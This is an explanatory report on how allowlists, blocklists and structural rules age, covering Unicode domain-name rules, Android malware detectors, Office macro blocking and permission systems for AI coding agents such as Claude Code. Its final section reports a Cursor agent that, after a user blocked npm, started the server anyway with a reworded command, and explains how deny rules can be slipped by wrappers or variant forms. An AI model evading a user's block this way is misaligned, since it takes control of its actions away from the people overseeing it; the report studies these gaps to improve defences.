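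The experts first thought the problem was limited to a few Arabic letters, but it is widespread. It also affects the Scandinavian letter "ø", because Unicode doesn't treat it as equal to an "o" followed by a combining stroke. The IETF left U+08A1 valid. Fältström admits that the underlying problem is still not fully understood.

The Consortium had acted correctly by its own criteria. It designs Unicode for all kinds of text, and a reader or program can usually tell a text's language from the context. But a domain name is short, is often an abbreviation and has no stated language. The IETF had based a safety rule on properties that the Consortium maintains for other purposes, and nobody had promised that they would suit this one.

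The calculation also doesn't address look-alikes from different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic "a". Both are ordinary letters, and how similar two characters look depends partly on the font. Saint-Andre and Blanchet advise each service to allow only a few scripts that its administrators understand, and to refuse names that mix scripts, which is another structural rule but applies to the whole name instead of each character.

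The organisations that register domain names are supposed to choose a subset of the characters that IDNA2008 allows. If they all did this carefully, many harmful names would never exist, but Klensin and Fältström write that relying on them "has often not worked out well in the past". To help, the IETF worked with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to develop a security profile for domain names. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) expanded its discussion of this profile for version 17.0 of Unicode.

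### When a property changes

The Consortium sometimes corrects the properties of existing characters, but most corrections don't affect the rule. For example, when the Consortium added the Georgian capitals, it also moved 46 existing Georgian letters from "other letter" to "lowercase letter". The rule accepts both categories, so those letters stayed valid.

Three corrections in Unicode 6.0 did change the result, as Faltstrom and Hoffman (2011), in *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, describe:

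| Character | Old category | New category | Status in domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada sign jihvamuliya, U+0CF1 | Other symbol | Other letter | Disallowed, then valid |
| Kannada sign upadhmaniya, U+0CF2 | Other symbol | Other letter | Disallowed, then valid |
| New Tai Lue Tham digit one, U+19DA | Decimal number | Other number | Valid, then disallowed |

The IETF could have added all three characters to the list of those that keep their old status. It left the list empty and accepted the changes because the characters were unlikely to occur in domain names. Austein (2011) reviewed the decision for security problems, found no cause for concern, and wrote that the method was working "at least for now".

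The same thing happened with Unicode 11.0, when a correction made a rare punctuation mark valid. The mark belongs to Sharada, a historical script from Kashmir. Fältström explains that keeping the mark's old status would have forced developers to change software already in use and treated the mark differently from similar marks in other scripts.

The list was therefore still empty after Unicode 12.0, whereas malware rules accumulate exceptions. One reason is that the IETF has to approve every entry. The IETF nevertheless broke its promise of stability for four obscure characters, probably without harming anyone. Accepting every correction would be a poor general policy, because people could lose the use of names they had paid for if a common letter became invalid.

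### Tables mistaken for the rule

Most people can't easily calculate a character's status, so the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official registers for internet standards, published tables of the results. These tables were only a convenience under the 2008 rules, but many people went on treating them as binding, as tables had been under the 2003 rules.

This caused trouble after people discovered the problem with U+08A1. In 2015 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, asked IANA not to issue tables for Unicode 7.0 until the IETF had found a solution. The tables stayed at version 6.0 for years. Some people concluded that they couldn't use later versions of Unicode in domain names, although the rule had covered those versions all along. In March 2019, according to the IETF's *Update to IDNA parameters registry of derived property values*,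 IANA was still checking the tables for versions 7.0 to 11.0 before publishing them together.

The pause was meant as a precaution, but it affected only people who waited for the tables. Programs that did the calculation themselves could accept U+08A1 as soon as they had Unicode 7.0. IANA has since labelled the tables unofficial and renamed the register. Klensin and Fältström suggest abolishing the tables if the confusion continues.

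### Reviews of new versions

The IETF had planned from the start to review each new version of Unicode, but the 2008 rules didn't set out clearly how to do it. Klensin and Fältström's document, published in 2020 as RFC 8753, requires two reviews of every major version:

1. An expert uses a program to calculate the status of all code points with the old and the new version and compares the results. This detects changes like those in Unicode 6.0.
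2. A team of experts examines the new characters for problems that the calculation can't detect, like the one with U+08A1. The work requires a team because no single person knows enough about all the scripts.

If the team has doubts about a character, it can mark the character as "under review" in IANA's tables. People should then treat the character as unsafe until the IETF decides. RFC 8753 also restores the original policy on corrections, which is that the IETF should add an exception to preserve a character's old status unless there is extremely strong evidence that keeping that status would cause significant harm.

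The reviews have fallen far behind Unicode's releases. The review for Unicode 11.0 was still unfinished when version 12.0 came out, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action*, so a combined review replaced it. The combined review appeared in March 2022, three years after Unicode 12.0, and is the last the IETF has completed. *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 15.0.0* (Fältström, 2024), a draft covering the versions up to 15.0, received an early verdict of "on the right track" but expired in December 2024. Its successor, *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 17.0.0* (Fältström, 2025), expired in September 2025, and nobody had revived it by late August 2026. At least five major versions, 13.0 to 17.0, therefore have no completed review.

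The IETF's *Unicode liaison relationship* describes a program that downloads the Unicode data and generates the tables for any version, so the automatic comparison is unlikely to be the obstacle. The expert examination takes longer, and any problem it finds may be hard to solve.

During such a delay, new letters still become valid as soon as a program has the new version of Unicode, including the few that an expert would have stopped. An ordinary allowlist would exclude them all until someone updated it. Both expired drafts marked some characters as "under review", but the IETF adopted neither, so these characters keep whatever status the calculation gives them.

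A late review is also harder to act on. By the time the IETF reviewed versions 7.0 to 11.0 in 2018, others had been calculating their own tables for years, and a new exception would have made their results wrong. Klensin and Fältström give this as part of the reason the IETF again accepted the Consortium's changes.

### Fixed and moving references

A rule can refer to an outside technical standard in two ways. A fixed reference names one version, as the 2003 rules named Unicode 3.2. A moving reference means whichever version is current. The 2008 rules work this way in practice, since programs use the version of Unicode they already have.

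When a rule uses a fixed reference, nobody outside can change the rule, and all programs that follow it should agree. But the rule never covers anything newer than the reference, so people who need newer items may extend it themselves. Fältström's 2022 review mentions programs that follow the 2003 rules but use tables their developers updated based on their own ideas of what the IETF would have done, so these programs no longer share a common rule.

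A moving reference covers new items, but it lets another organisation change the rule, as the Consortium did when it reclassified the New Tai Lue digit. The "current" version also differs between computers, so a program with recent Unicode data will accept a name containing the Sharada mark, while one with older data will reject it.

Programs sometimes even convert the same address into different names. *Transparent IDN Resolution* (Rodenhaeuser, 2026) reports that the built-in functions of Java and Python still follow the 2003 rules. Other programs use the Unicode Consortium's compromise between the 2003 and 2008 rules, but they can also disagree if some have older copies of its conversion table. Programs with older tables convert "STRAẞE.de" to "strasse.de", while those with newer tables produce a different name. Two programs on the same computer could therefore take a user to different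 websites.

The Consortium's compromise is itself based on a table, which the Consortium updates for every version of Unicode. A table can therefore keep up if the organisation that adds the items also maintains the table, as OpenBSD's developers do with their classes of system calls. Every program must still get the new table, but a program that uses a calculation must also get up-to-date Unicode data.

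It can be hard to tell whether a document refers to a fixed version or to the latest one. The bibliography of RFC 8264 lists a data file for Unicode 10.0.0, but the link beside it leads to the latest version. A programmer who uses the version named in the title will have different data from one who follows the link.

Rule writers can make a moving reference safer by relying on properties that the publisher has promised not to change. Saint-Andre and Blanchet warn that the width of East Asian characters, a property their framework uses, is not guaranteed to stay the same. Broad tests also help, as the Georgian letters showed. If a change still gets through, an administrator can use the tables IANA keeps for older versions of Unicode to find out why a name that passed one year failed the next.

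## Rules by property against malware: program behaviour and file origin

Malware is a harder test than Unicode of whether rules based on properties last, because malware authors try to evade detectors, while Unicode's maintainers aren't trying to get dangerous names past a rule. Researchers have followed two such properties for years: how an Android app uses operating system functions, and whether a document came from the internet.

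### Why lists of calls go out of date

An app has to call a function in Android's application programming interface (API) to read a phone's identification number or open a network connection. Android 10's API had about 59,000 functions. Malware calls some of them more often than harmless apps do, so a detector can look for those calls.

DroidAPIMiner, a malware detector from 2013, relied on 169 API calls that were frequent in malware and at least 6% more common there than in harmless apps. Analysts usually write malware signatures by hand. Here a program chose the calls by counting them, but the result was still a list of names.

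Such a list goes out of date as Android itself changes. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows the official documentation for getDeviceId, a function that returns a phone's identification number. Google now advises developers to use getImei or getMeid instead. An app that follows this advice still gets the number but no longer matches a list that contains only the old name.

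Malware authors may make the same change to keep their programs working or to avoid detection. *DRMD* (2025) describes both drift and reaction in Android apps. Harmless apps change as developers add features, while malware changes to look more like harmless apps. Together, these changes can quickly lower detection rates. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the security company Kaspersky in which a commercial machine-learning detector's detection rate fell from almost 100% to below 80% in three months.

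### How MaMaDroid works

Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016), in *MAMADROID*, proposed a detector that ignores the names of individual functions. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the app's code without running it and works out the order in which functions can call one another.
2. It replaces each call with the package that contains the function, or with a broader group called a family. For example, getMessage belongs to the package java.lang and the family java.
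3. It calculates how often a call to one package leads to a call to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one.
4. A machine-learning program compares these probabilities with those of known malicious and harmless apps.

Suppose an app's code contains eight steps that start from android.telephony, the package for phone functions. Six lead to java.net, which handles network connections, and two lead to android.util, which contains general tools. The probabilities are:

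telephony → net: 6/8 = 0.75

telephony → util: 2/8 = 0.25

If the developer replaces getDeviceId with getImei, both probabilities stay the same, because the two functions belong to the same package, android.telephony. This is a structural rule, and it needs no change to cover a function that Google adds to an existing package next year. The model needs to be extended only when Google adds a new package, which happens much less often than adding a function.

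The order of the calls also helps separate malware from other apps. Any app with the right permission can record sound, but an app that always checks which other apps are running before it records may be spying on conversations.

### MaMaDroid's results on newer malware

In an extended version of the study, Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017), in *MaMaDroid*, used 43,940 apps from October 2010 to May 2016. They trained MaMaDroid and DroidAPIMiner on older malware and tested them on newer malware. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of the malware that the detector flags):

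F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. Misses lower the recall, and false blocks lower the precision. These are some of the scores, with MaMaDroid working at the level of packages:

| Training malware | Harmless apps | Detector | Tested on 2013 malware | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 | MaMaDroid | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
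| 2013 | 2013 | DroidAPIMiner | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2014 | 2013 | MaMaDroid | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 2014 | 2013 | DroidAPIMiner | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2014 | 2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 2014 | 2016 | DroidAPIMiner | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

On average, MaMaDroid scored 0.87 on malware one year newer than its training data and 0.75 on malware two years newer. DroidAPIMiner scored 0.46 and 0.42. These averages exaggerate the difference in ageing, because DroidAPIMiner often did badly even on malware from its own training year, so its score had little room to fall. The last two rows of the table are more informative because both detectors started well. In those rows, DroidAPIMiner lost 0.27 over two years and MaMaDroid lost 0.18, so grouping the calls seems to have slowed the ageing without stopping it. When trained on 2013 malware, MaMaDroid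 was worse than DroidAPIMiner by 2016.

MaMaDroid's later errors were mostly missed malware. But in each row, the harmless apps for training and testing came from the same collection, so only the malware got newer. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether changes in harmless apps would cause false blocks.

Onwuzurike and colleagues also built a variant that counts calls to each package and ignores their order. It averaged 0.81 after one year and 0.76 after two, so the packages alone may account for much of MaMaDroid's durability. On malware from the training year, the variant scored much lower than MaMaDroid, with 0.53 against 0.92 for 2016. But its results are erratic. After training on 2013 malware, it scored 0.55 on malware from that year and 0.95 on malware from the next, an increase that ageing can't explain.

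### Tests that respect dates

Many published scores for malware detectors come from cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all their apps, train the detector on nine tenths of them, test it on the rest, and repeat this until they have tested every app. The detector may therefore train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a single later variant in the training data can let the detector recognise many earlier ones.

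Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every app in the training data is older than every app in the test.
2. The malicious and harmless apps come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The test contains a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The share of malware changes the F1 score even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 64% and its F1 score is 0.71. If 860 of the 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 688 malicious apps and seven harmless ones, so its precision rises to 99% and its F1 score to 0.88.

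Pendlebury and colleagues tested MaMaDroid and Drebin on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious. Drebin looks for individual features such as permissions, calls and network addresses. In cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, Drebin fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid to 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features scored 0.64. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three, up to 0.99, but in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious.

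Drebin relied on many specific names and still lost less accuracy than MaMaDroid. This is a serious objection to the idea that a more abstract rule must last longer.

Onwuzurike and colleagues reply that many of their experiments respected the order of dates, and that nobody knows the true share of malware. But malware made up at least 49.7% of their test sets, while the estimates that Pendlebury and colleagues collected range from 6% to 18.8%. The experiment in the last two rows of the earlier table also combined malware from 2014 with harmless apps from 2016, so both detectors may have partly learned to tell the years apart.

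In a later version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the number of apps and extended the period to 2018. They left out MaMaDroid because of its limited success in the earlier tests. They also examined Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less drift than on Android.

### Grouping calls by meaning

MaMaDroid groups functions by the package programmers put them in, which doesn't always match what the functions do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of XLoader, Android malware that spies on users and steals banking details. Three successive versions sent stolen data over three kinds of network connection. The functions for these connections belong to three different packages, so MaMaDroid would register a change even though the purpose was the same.

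Zhang and colleagues' APIGraph uses Google's documentation to find functions with similar meanings. For example, all three of XLoader's functions need permission to use the internet and can report the same kind of error. APIGraph extracted 121,345 such relations from the documentation for Android 10. It then represented each function as a point, with functions that have similar relations close together, and divided them into 2,000 groups. A detector can use these groups instead of the names of functions or packages.

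Zhang and colleagues added APIGraph to four detectors and tested them on 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018, with a realistic share of malware. They trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next. In a second experiment, they started with detectors trained on 2012 and retrained them with newly labelled apps whenever the F1 score fell below 0.8, until it reached 0.9 again:

| Detector | Average F1 in the following year | With APIGraph | Apps to label, 2013–2018 | With APIGraph |
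|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 0.63 | 0.75 | 22,411 | 14,999 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.73 | 0.88 | 20,767 | 12,913 |
| Drebin | 0.75 | 0.87 | 167,005 | 6,173 |
| Drebin with a neural network | 0.80 | 0.87 | 28,408 | 9,292 |

All four detectors improved. Drebin's 96% saving is probably unusual, because a detector that has difficulty reaching the 0.9 target can use up a huge number of labelled apps. MaMaDroid's 33% saving still means analysts have thousands fewer apps to examine.

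Like the rules for domain names, APIGraph relies on information that another organisation records for its own purposes. Google documents new functions as it adds them, so APIGraph can regroup the functions after each release. Two security experts spent about three days writing patterns that extract the relations from the documentation, and the move from Android 9 to Android 10 required no new ones.

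Researchers have also applied this idea to Windows. *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) applies APIGraph to five detectors for Android and Windows. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) compares two versions of a malicious program and finds that they use some different functions but access similar files and system settings. This suggests that the resources a program accesses may change more slowly than the functions it uses to access them.

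### What still decays

Two recent collections of Android apps allow much longer tests. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained standard detectors on Drebin-style features of apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector that did best on apps from those years scored 0.97 on them, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

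Part of this fall may come from the changing share of malware. The scores dropped sharply in 2017 and 2024, two of the years for which Haque and colleagues could find relatively little malware, and a smaller share of malware lowers the F1 score by itself. The share of malware that a detector misses doesn't depend on how common malware is, and it rose from under 3% to 51% and then 64%, so the detector did get worse with age.

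The share of harmless apps that the detector flagged stayed low, at 1.3% in the last period. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time than malware. However, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a related collection of 858,859 apps, the features of harmless apps changed more than those of malware, by the paper's measure.

Both findings can be true if the detector has learned to look for signs of old malware. New harmless apps lack those signs, however much they have changed, so the detector lets them through, along with any new malware that lacks them too. In practice the detector works like a blocklist, allowing anything unfamiliar by default.

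*McNdroid* also provides a test of whether behaviour ages more slowly than code. Kamol and colleagues examined each app in three ways. They recorded features of its code and declared permissions, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the structure of its calls. They trained detectors on 2013 and tested them on later years. One widely used type of detector, LightGBM, had these average F1 scores:

| What the detector examines | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
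|---|---|---|---|
| Code and permissions | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Structure of calls | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The scores varied widely from year to year, so small differences mean little. Still, behaviour and structure clearly didn't last longer than code and permissions. The structure of calls changed most, probably because Google and app developers kept changing the functions and tools they used.

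This isn't a clean test of abstraction, because both kinds of data contained the kind of names that go out of date. The behaviour data included domain names, file names and commands, and the data on structure relied partly on a list of sensitive functions fixed in 2013. A rule that is said to describe behaviour can therefore still go out of date.

Regular updates helped more than the choice of features. With one method of choosing 400 apps a month for experts to label, the score of a detector based on code and permissions fell from 0.87 in 2016–2017 to 0.71 in 2018–2025, which was still far better than the detectors that nobody updated. With another method, CADE, the score fell to 0.21, so performance depends heavily on how an updating system uses its labelled apps.

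These studies can't separate drift from reaction. MaMaDroid and the others are research programs, so few malware authors had reason to respond to them in particular. Microsoft's rules for attachments and documents are a better place to look for reaction, because they affect many people and have known dates.

### Blocklists of file types

Microsoft's email program, Outlook, blocks some attachments by their extension, the ending of a file name that indicates which program should open the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans 38 file extensions from Outlook to stop you downloading viruses* describes one batch of additions to the block list, which included extensions for Java, PowerShell and Python files. Some of the additions covered file types that could exploit flaws in other companies' software. Many of those flaws had already been fixed, but Microsoft wanted to protect people who still used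 old versions, so blocking an extension can be useful long after the flaw is fixed.

In June 2025, Microsoft's *Update to Default blocked file types in Outlook web and new Outlook* announced that Outlook would block two more file types, .library-ms and .search-ms, from July. According to Techzine's *Microsoft makes Outlook safer with more attachment blocking*, the security company Symantec had reported an attack involving .library-ms files in February, about five months before the block. Attackers had been exploiting the Windows feature behind .search-ms files since June 2022. That suggests an update lag of three years, although the early attacks may not all have used email attachments.

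Microsoft described both types as "rarely used" and allowed administrators to unblock them. Petri reproduces an earlier notice that describes another batch of file types the same way. Blocking a rare file type stops few legitimate files, so a blocklist works reasonably well here. Microsoft couldn't block Word documents and Excel spreadsheets this way, because offices exchange them all day.

### Blocking macros by origin

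Word and Excel files can contain macros, small programs that automate repetitive work but that attackers also use to install malware. In February 2022 Microsoft announced a structural rule that would block most harmful macros and leave useful ones alone. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office would block macros in files from the internet.

The rule depends on a hidden label called the Mark of the Web. Windows programs attach it to files that a user downloads or receives from outside. When the user opens a document, Office checks for the mark. If the mark shows that the file came from the internet, Office blocks the macros and displays a warning. If the mark names a trusted site, or there is no mark, the user's ordinary macro settings apply.

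The rule works only if every program and file format passes the mark on. Some container formats, which hold other files inside them, didn't do this reliably, so a document could arrive from the internet without a mark and Office would treat it like a local file. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security firm Outflank had demonstrated this weakness in 2020, two years before the new rule.

The weakness was serious because the Mark of the Web identifies suspicious files, and the default is to trust files without it. A malicious file that loses its mark therefore escapes the check. With the tokens that websites attach to their scripts, a missing token instead causes the browser to block a legitimate script. Microsoft could hardly have reversed the default, because documents that people create on their own computers have no mark either.

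### How attackers responded

Attackers began to move away from macros before the rule was fully in force. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% from October 2021 to June 2022. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with the main type of macro in October and just over 21 in June. Microsoft suspended the rollout in early July after complaints, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* gives 27 July as the restart date.

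Over about the same period, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft blocked malicious macros, but hackers have found another way*, the use of container files rose by approximately 175%. The use of shortcut files, which open another file or program, rose by 1,675%, to almost 18 times its earlier level, though the number may have been tiny at first. It surged in February, the month of Microsoft's announcement.

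The figures show that attackers gave up a favourite method within months and moved to file types that the rule didn't cover well. The timing is strong evidence that they were reacting to the rule, though some of the fall in macros may be due to a separate block on an older type of macro, which Microsoft had announced in October 2021. The figures all come from email monitored by one security company, and they don't show whether the total number of successful attacks fell.

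The replacements didn't last long either. IBM recorded a large wave of malicious attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in the first three months of 2023 and very few afterwards. IBM's researchers think the drop came from Microsoft blocking dangerous types of embedded files in April. The disk-image format ISO, popular with attackers in 2022, fell to 3% of the malicious containers and archives IBM observed in 2023, while other formats became more common.

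The macro rule covered all marked documents with macros, which forced attackers to switch to other formats. Microsoft or the companies that filter email still had to make a new decision about each new format.

### What abstraction costs

A broad property can leave out the detail that separates harmful items from harmless ones. Onwuzurike and colleagues sorted calls into families and counted them, ignoring their order. No family was more common in the malware from 2010 to 2013 than in harmless apps, so the variant that relied on such differences couldn't produce a model for those years.

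Too much detail also causes problems. MaMaDroid can group calls by class, a smaller unit than a package. On malware from the training year, grouping by class raised the average F1 score by only 0.0012. On malware two years newer, the score was 0.59, compared with an average of 0.75 for packages. Onwuzurike and colleagues therefore recommend packages as the best compromise, though the right level of detail could differ for another kind of malware or another operating system.

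Some harmful apps behave almost exactly like harmless ones. Of 114 malicious apps that MaMaDroid missed when it grouped API calls by family, 45% were adware. These were mostly copies of ordinary apps in which someone had replaced the advertising component to collect the money. The apps still displayed advertisements, so their behaviour gave little sign of the fraud.

Harmless apps can also behave like malware. MaMaDroid wrongly flagged an emergency app that sends text messages to several of the user's contacts, because malicious apps often send messages this way. An app's API calls don't show whether the user wanted the messages sent.

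Even a low rate of such mistakes creates a lot of work. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit at most 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can examine 80 suspicious programs a day. If 9,000 of the 10,000 apps are harmless and a detector wrongly flags 1.3% of those, as in *LAMDA*, it produces 117 false alarms a day, more than an average company could check even if it ignored every correct alarm.

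The macro rule caused false blocks for a different reason. Many companies keep their documents on Microsoft's online services, OneDrive and SharePoint, so a colleague's spreadsheet may technically come from the internet. After suspending the rollout, Microsoft added about a thousand words to its instructions for administrators, according to Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes*. Most of the new text explained how to open documents that the rule had blocked by mistake.

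One option Microsoft recommends is adding the company's OneDrive and SharePoint addresses to the list of trusted sites. This restores the macros in colleagues' spreadsheets, but it also lifts the block on every other file stored there, including any that an intruder uploads from an employee's account.

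## Permission rules for AI agents that use tools

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. Each request to take one of these actions is a tool call, and a permission system determines how to handle it. Course slides from UT Austin summarize the system's job as deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask a person first.

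An agent's model composes each command afresh and can write the same action in many ways, so a rule may miss a command even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Word filters and malware signatures have this problem to a lesser degree. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes blocking npm, a program for running JavaScript projects, because the agent kept starting a web server. The agent later started the server anyway with a slightly different command.

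### How Claude Code matches a tool call

Anthropic documents the permission system of its coding agent, Claude Code, in detail. Users write rules in three lists. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes the program ask the user first, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. Claude Code checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later rule is more specific.

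Suppose a company denies every command that begins with "aws", the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, and a developer allows "aws s3 ls", which only lists stored files. The command stays blocked because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Deny rules for files can have exceptions, but only from the same source as the rule, so a project's settings can't weaken the company's.

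The order in which an agent checks its permission lists affects the result. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask, while Claude Code checks ask before allow. If a user allows all commands of the version-control program git but wants to be asked before "git push", which sends code to a shared server, Claude Code will ask and Docker's software won't.

Claude Code doesn't always enforce deny rules either. On a computer without company-managed settings or a business login, an add-on called a mod can approve a tool call that a deny rule blocks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that programs like Claude Code settle every refusal before checking anything else, but says the software it describes doesn't yet do this.

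If no rule matches, the result depends on the mode that the user has chosen. Anthropic describes several, including these four:

| Mode | What happens to a new shell command that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A second model, called a classifier, reviews the command |
| dontAsk | Claude Code refuses it |
| bypassPermissions | Claude Code runs it, with a few exceptions |

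The same three lists can therefore have four different defaults. If the deny rules don't cover a command, the user has to answer one extra question in Manual mode, but in bypassPermissions mode usually nothing else stops the command.

Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whatever the model outputs. Many developers also put instructions for the agent in a text file in the project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of four coding agents in which such a file worked only as advice, and its effect varied by agent. The test was small, with 15 runs per boundary, but Anthropic says much the same about its own instruction files.

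### New commands, options and tools

Most of the difficult rules concern the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A shell rule contains the text of a command, with an asterisk for any part that may vary. The rule "git log *" allows the command that displays a project's history, with any options, including those git's developers add later. The broader rule "git *" also allows any new git command. A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command, so Claude Code asks for permission again if the command includes a new option.

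A deny rule with an asterisk also covers options added to a program later, but it doesn't cover a new program that does the same thing under another name.

One line can contain several commands joined by symbols. Claude Code recognises seven separators, including the line break, and splits the line at them before matching the parts against its rules. Every part needs permission, but a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part. If the program can't fully parse a line, it asks the user, so unfamiliar shell syntax should not be silently approved.

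Wrappers are programs that run other programs, such as "timeout", which stops a program after a set time. Claude Code removes certain wrappers before matching, so a rule for "npm test" also covers a test with a 30-second limit. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists five wrappers, plus xargs when it has no options, and the current edition adds three more. Users can't extend the list. Until Anthropic adds a new wrapper to it, rules for the program inside that wrapper won't match. Claude Code then asks about commands the user has already allowed and may run commands the user has denied.

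Claude Code also has a built-in allowlist of commands that only read, such as "ls", which lists files, and "grep", which searches them. It runs these without asking for permission in every mode, apart from listed exceptions, because some of these programs can also delete files or reveal private data with certain options. The earlier edition describes two such exceptions, and the current one describes nine. Part of the increase may come from fuller documentation, but Anthropic says that one check, on the program "ps", arrived with a particular version of Claude Code.

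Anthropic has also narrowed an exception in Claude Code, which used to ask for permission whenever a command line changed folder and then ran git. It no longer asks if the line changes to the folder it is already in. Long and Evans found maintainers of Sigma rules making the same kind of alternating corrections. The list will need more corrections, because somebody has to notice whenever a listed program gains an option that can write data.

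PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, has several names for some commands. Claude Code converts common aliases to the full name before matching, so a rule for "Get-ChildItem", which lists a folder, also covers "gci", "ls" and "dir". It presumably doesn't convert less common aliases. It also doesn't convert names everywhere. For example, a rule that denies helper agents the model "opus" doesn't match a call that gives the model's full identifier.

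Tools change their names too. In Cowork, another Anthropic product, the agent runs commands through a tool with a different name from the one in Claude Code. A deny rule for Claude Code's whole shell tool also applies to Cowork's tool, but allow rules don't carry over. Claude Code treats links between files similarly. An allow rule must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one. Because deny rules are read broadly and allow rules narrowly, most doubtful cases end in a question or a refusal.

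Some permission rules never take effect. Claude Code accepts a file rule for its "Write" tool but never matches it, because it checks file rules only for "Edit" and "Read". It warns users about a deny rule for an unknown tool, which catches typing errors, but not about one for a tool that Anthropic has removed. Errors that invalidate a whole list matter more. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a completely invalid list of denied servers blocks nothing, so a restriction that must still work despite a typing error should be an allowlist.

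### Rules about the rest of the command

Users often want to allow a program only for a certain purpose, so they write a pattern that its arguments (the text after the program's name) must match. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" and gives the example of a rule that allows "curl", a program that fetches web addresses, only for addresses that begin with "http://github.com/". The rule doesn't match if the model writes "https" or puts an option before the address.

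When a command is written differently from the form a rule expects, the user gets a needless question if it is an allow rule, but a deny rule fails to catch the command. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces, and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Anthropic suggests denying curl and similar programs altogether and letting the agent fetch pages with a separate tool, WebFetch. Rules for WebFetch match the website name that the program extracts from the address, so capitals and options make no difference. These rules control only WebFetch, so an agent that can run shell commands may still reach the internet through another program. Anthropic therefore advises adding a sandbox where the restriction must hold.

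*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) shows how much work a deny list of commands can take. The project had to keep a coding agent from reading two locations in a body of research software. Its maintainers revised the deny list for five weeks, though the two locations stayed the same. One revision added 30 rules but no new names, so the new rules only covered more forms of things the list already mentioned. The list grew because the maintainers were still discovering ways to do something that had been possible all along, which is neither drift nor reaction in the usual sense.

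### How allow rules widen

Each permission question interrupts the user, who can prevent repeats by saving an allow rule. When Claude Code asks about "npm test", the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", which saves a rule for all future sessions in the project. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) treats such replies as changes to the agent's policy, although the user may only want to continue the task. Anthropic offers the option only when the question can show everything the new rule would allow.

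Rules that users write themselves have no such limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs any program the agent gives it, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

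Anthropic doesn't say what the two smaller percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule had allowed almost anything. If they are shares of only the people who wrote rules, slightly under half of those people had done so, or about 24% of all users.

OpenAI has the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always let Codex start another copy of itself without the usual checks. These users worked at an AI company, so ignorance of what agents can do probably doesn't explain their choices.

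Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. Similarly, some Docker users switched off the whole system call filter when it interfered with their work.

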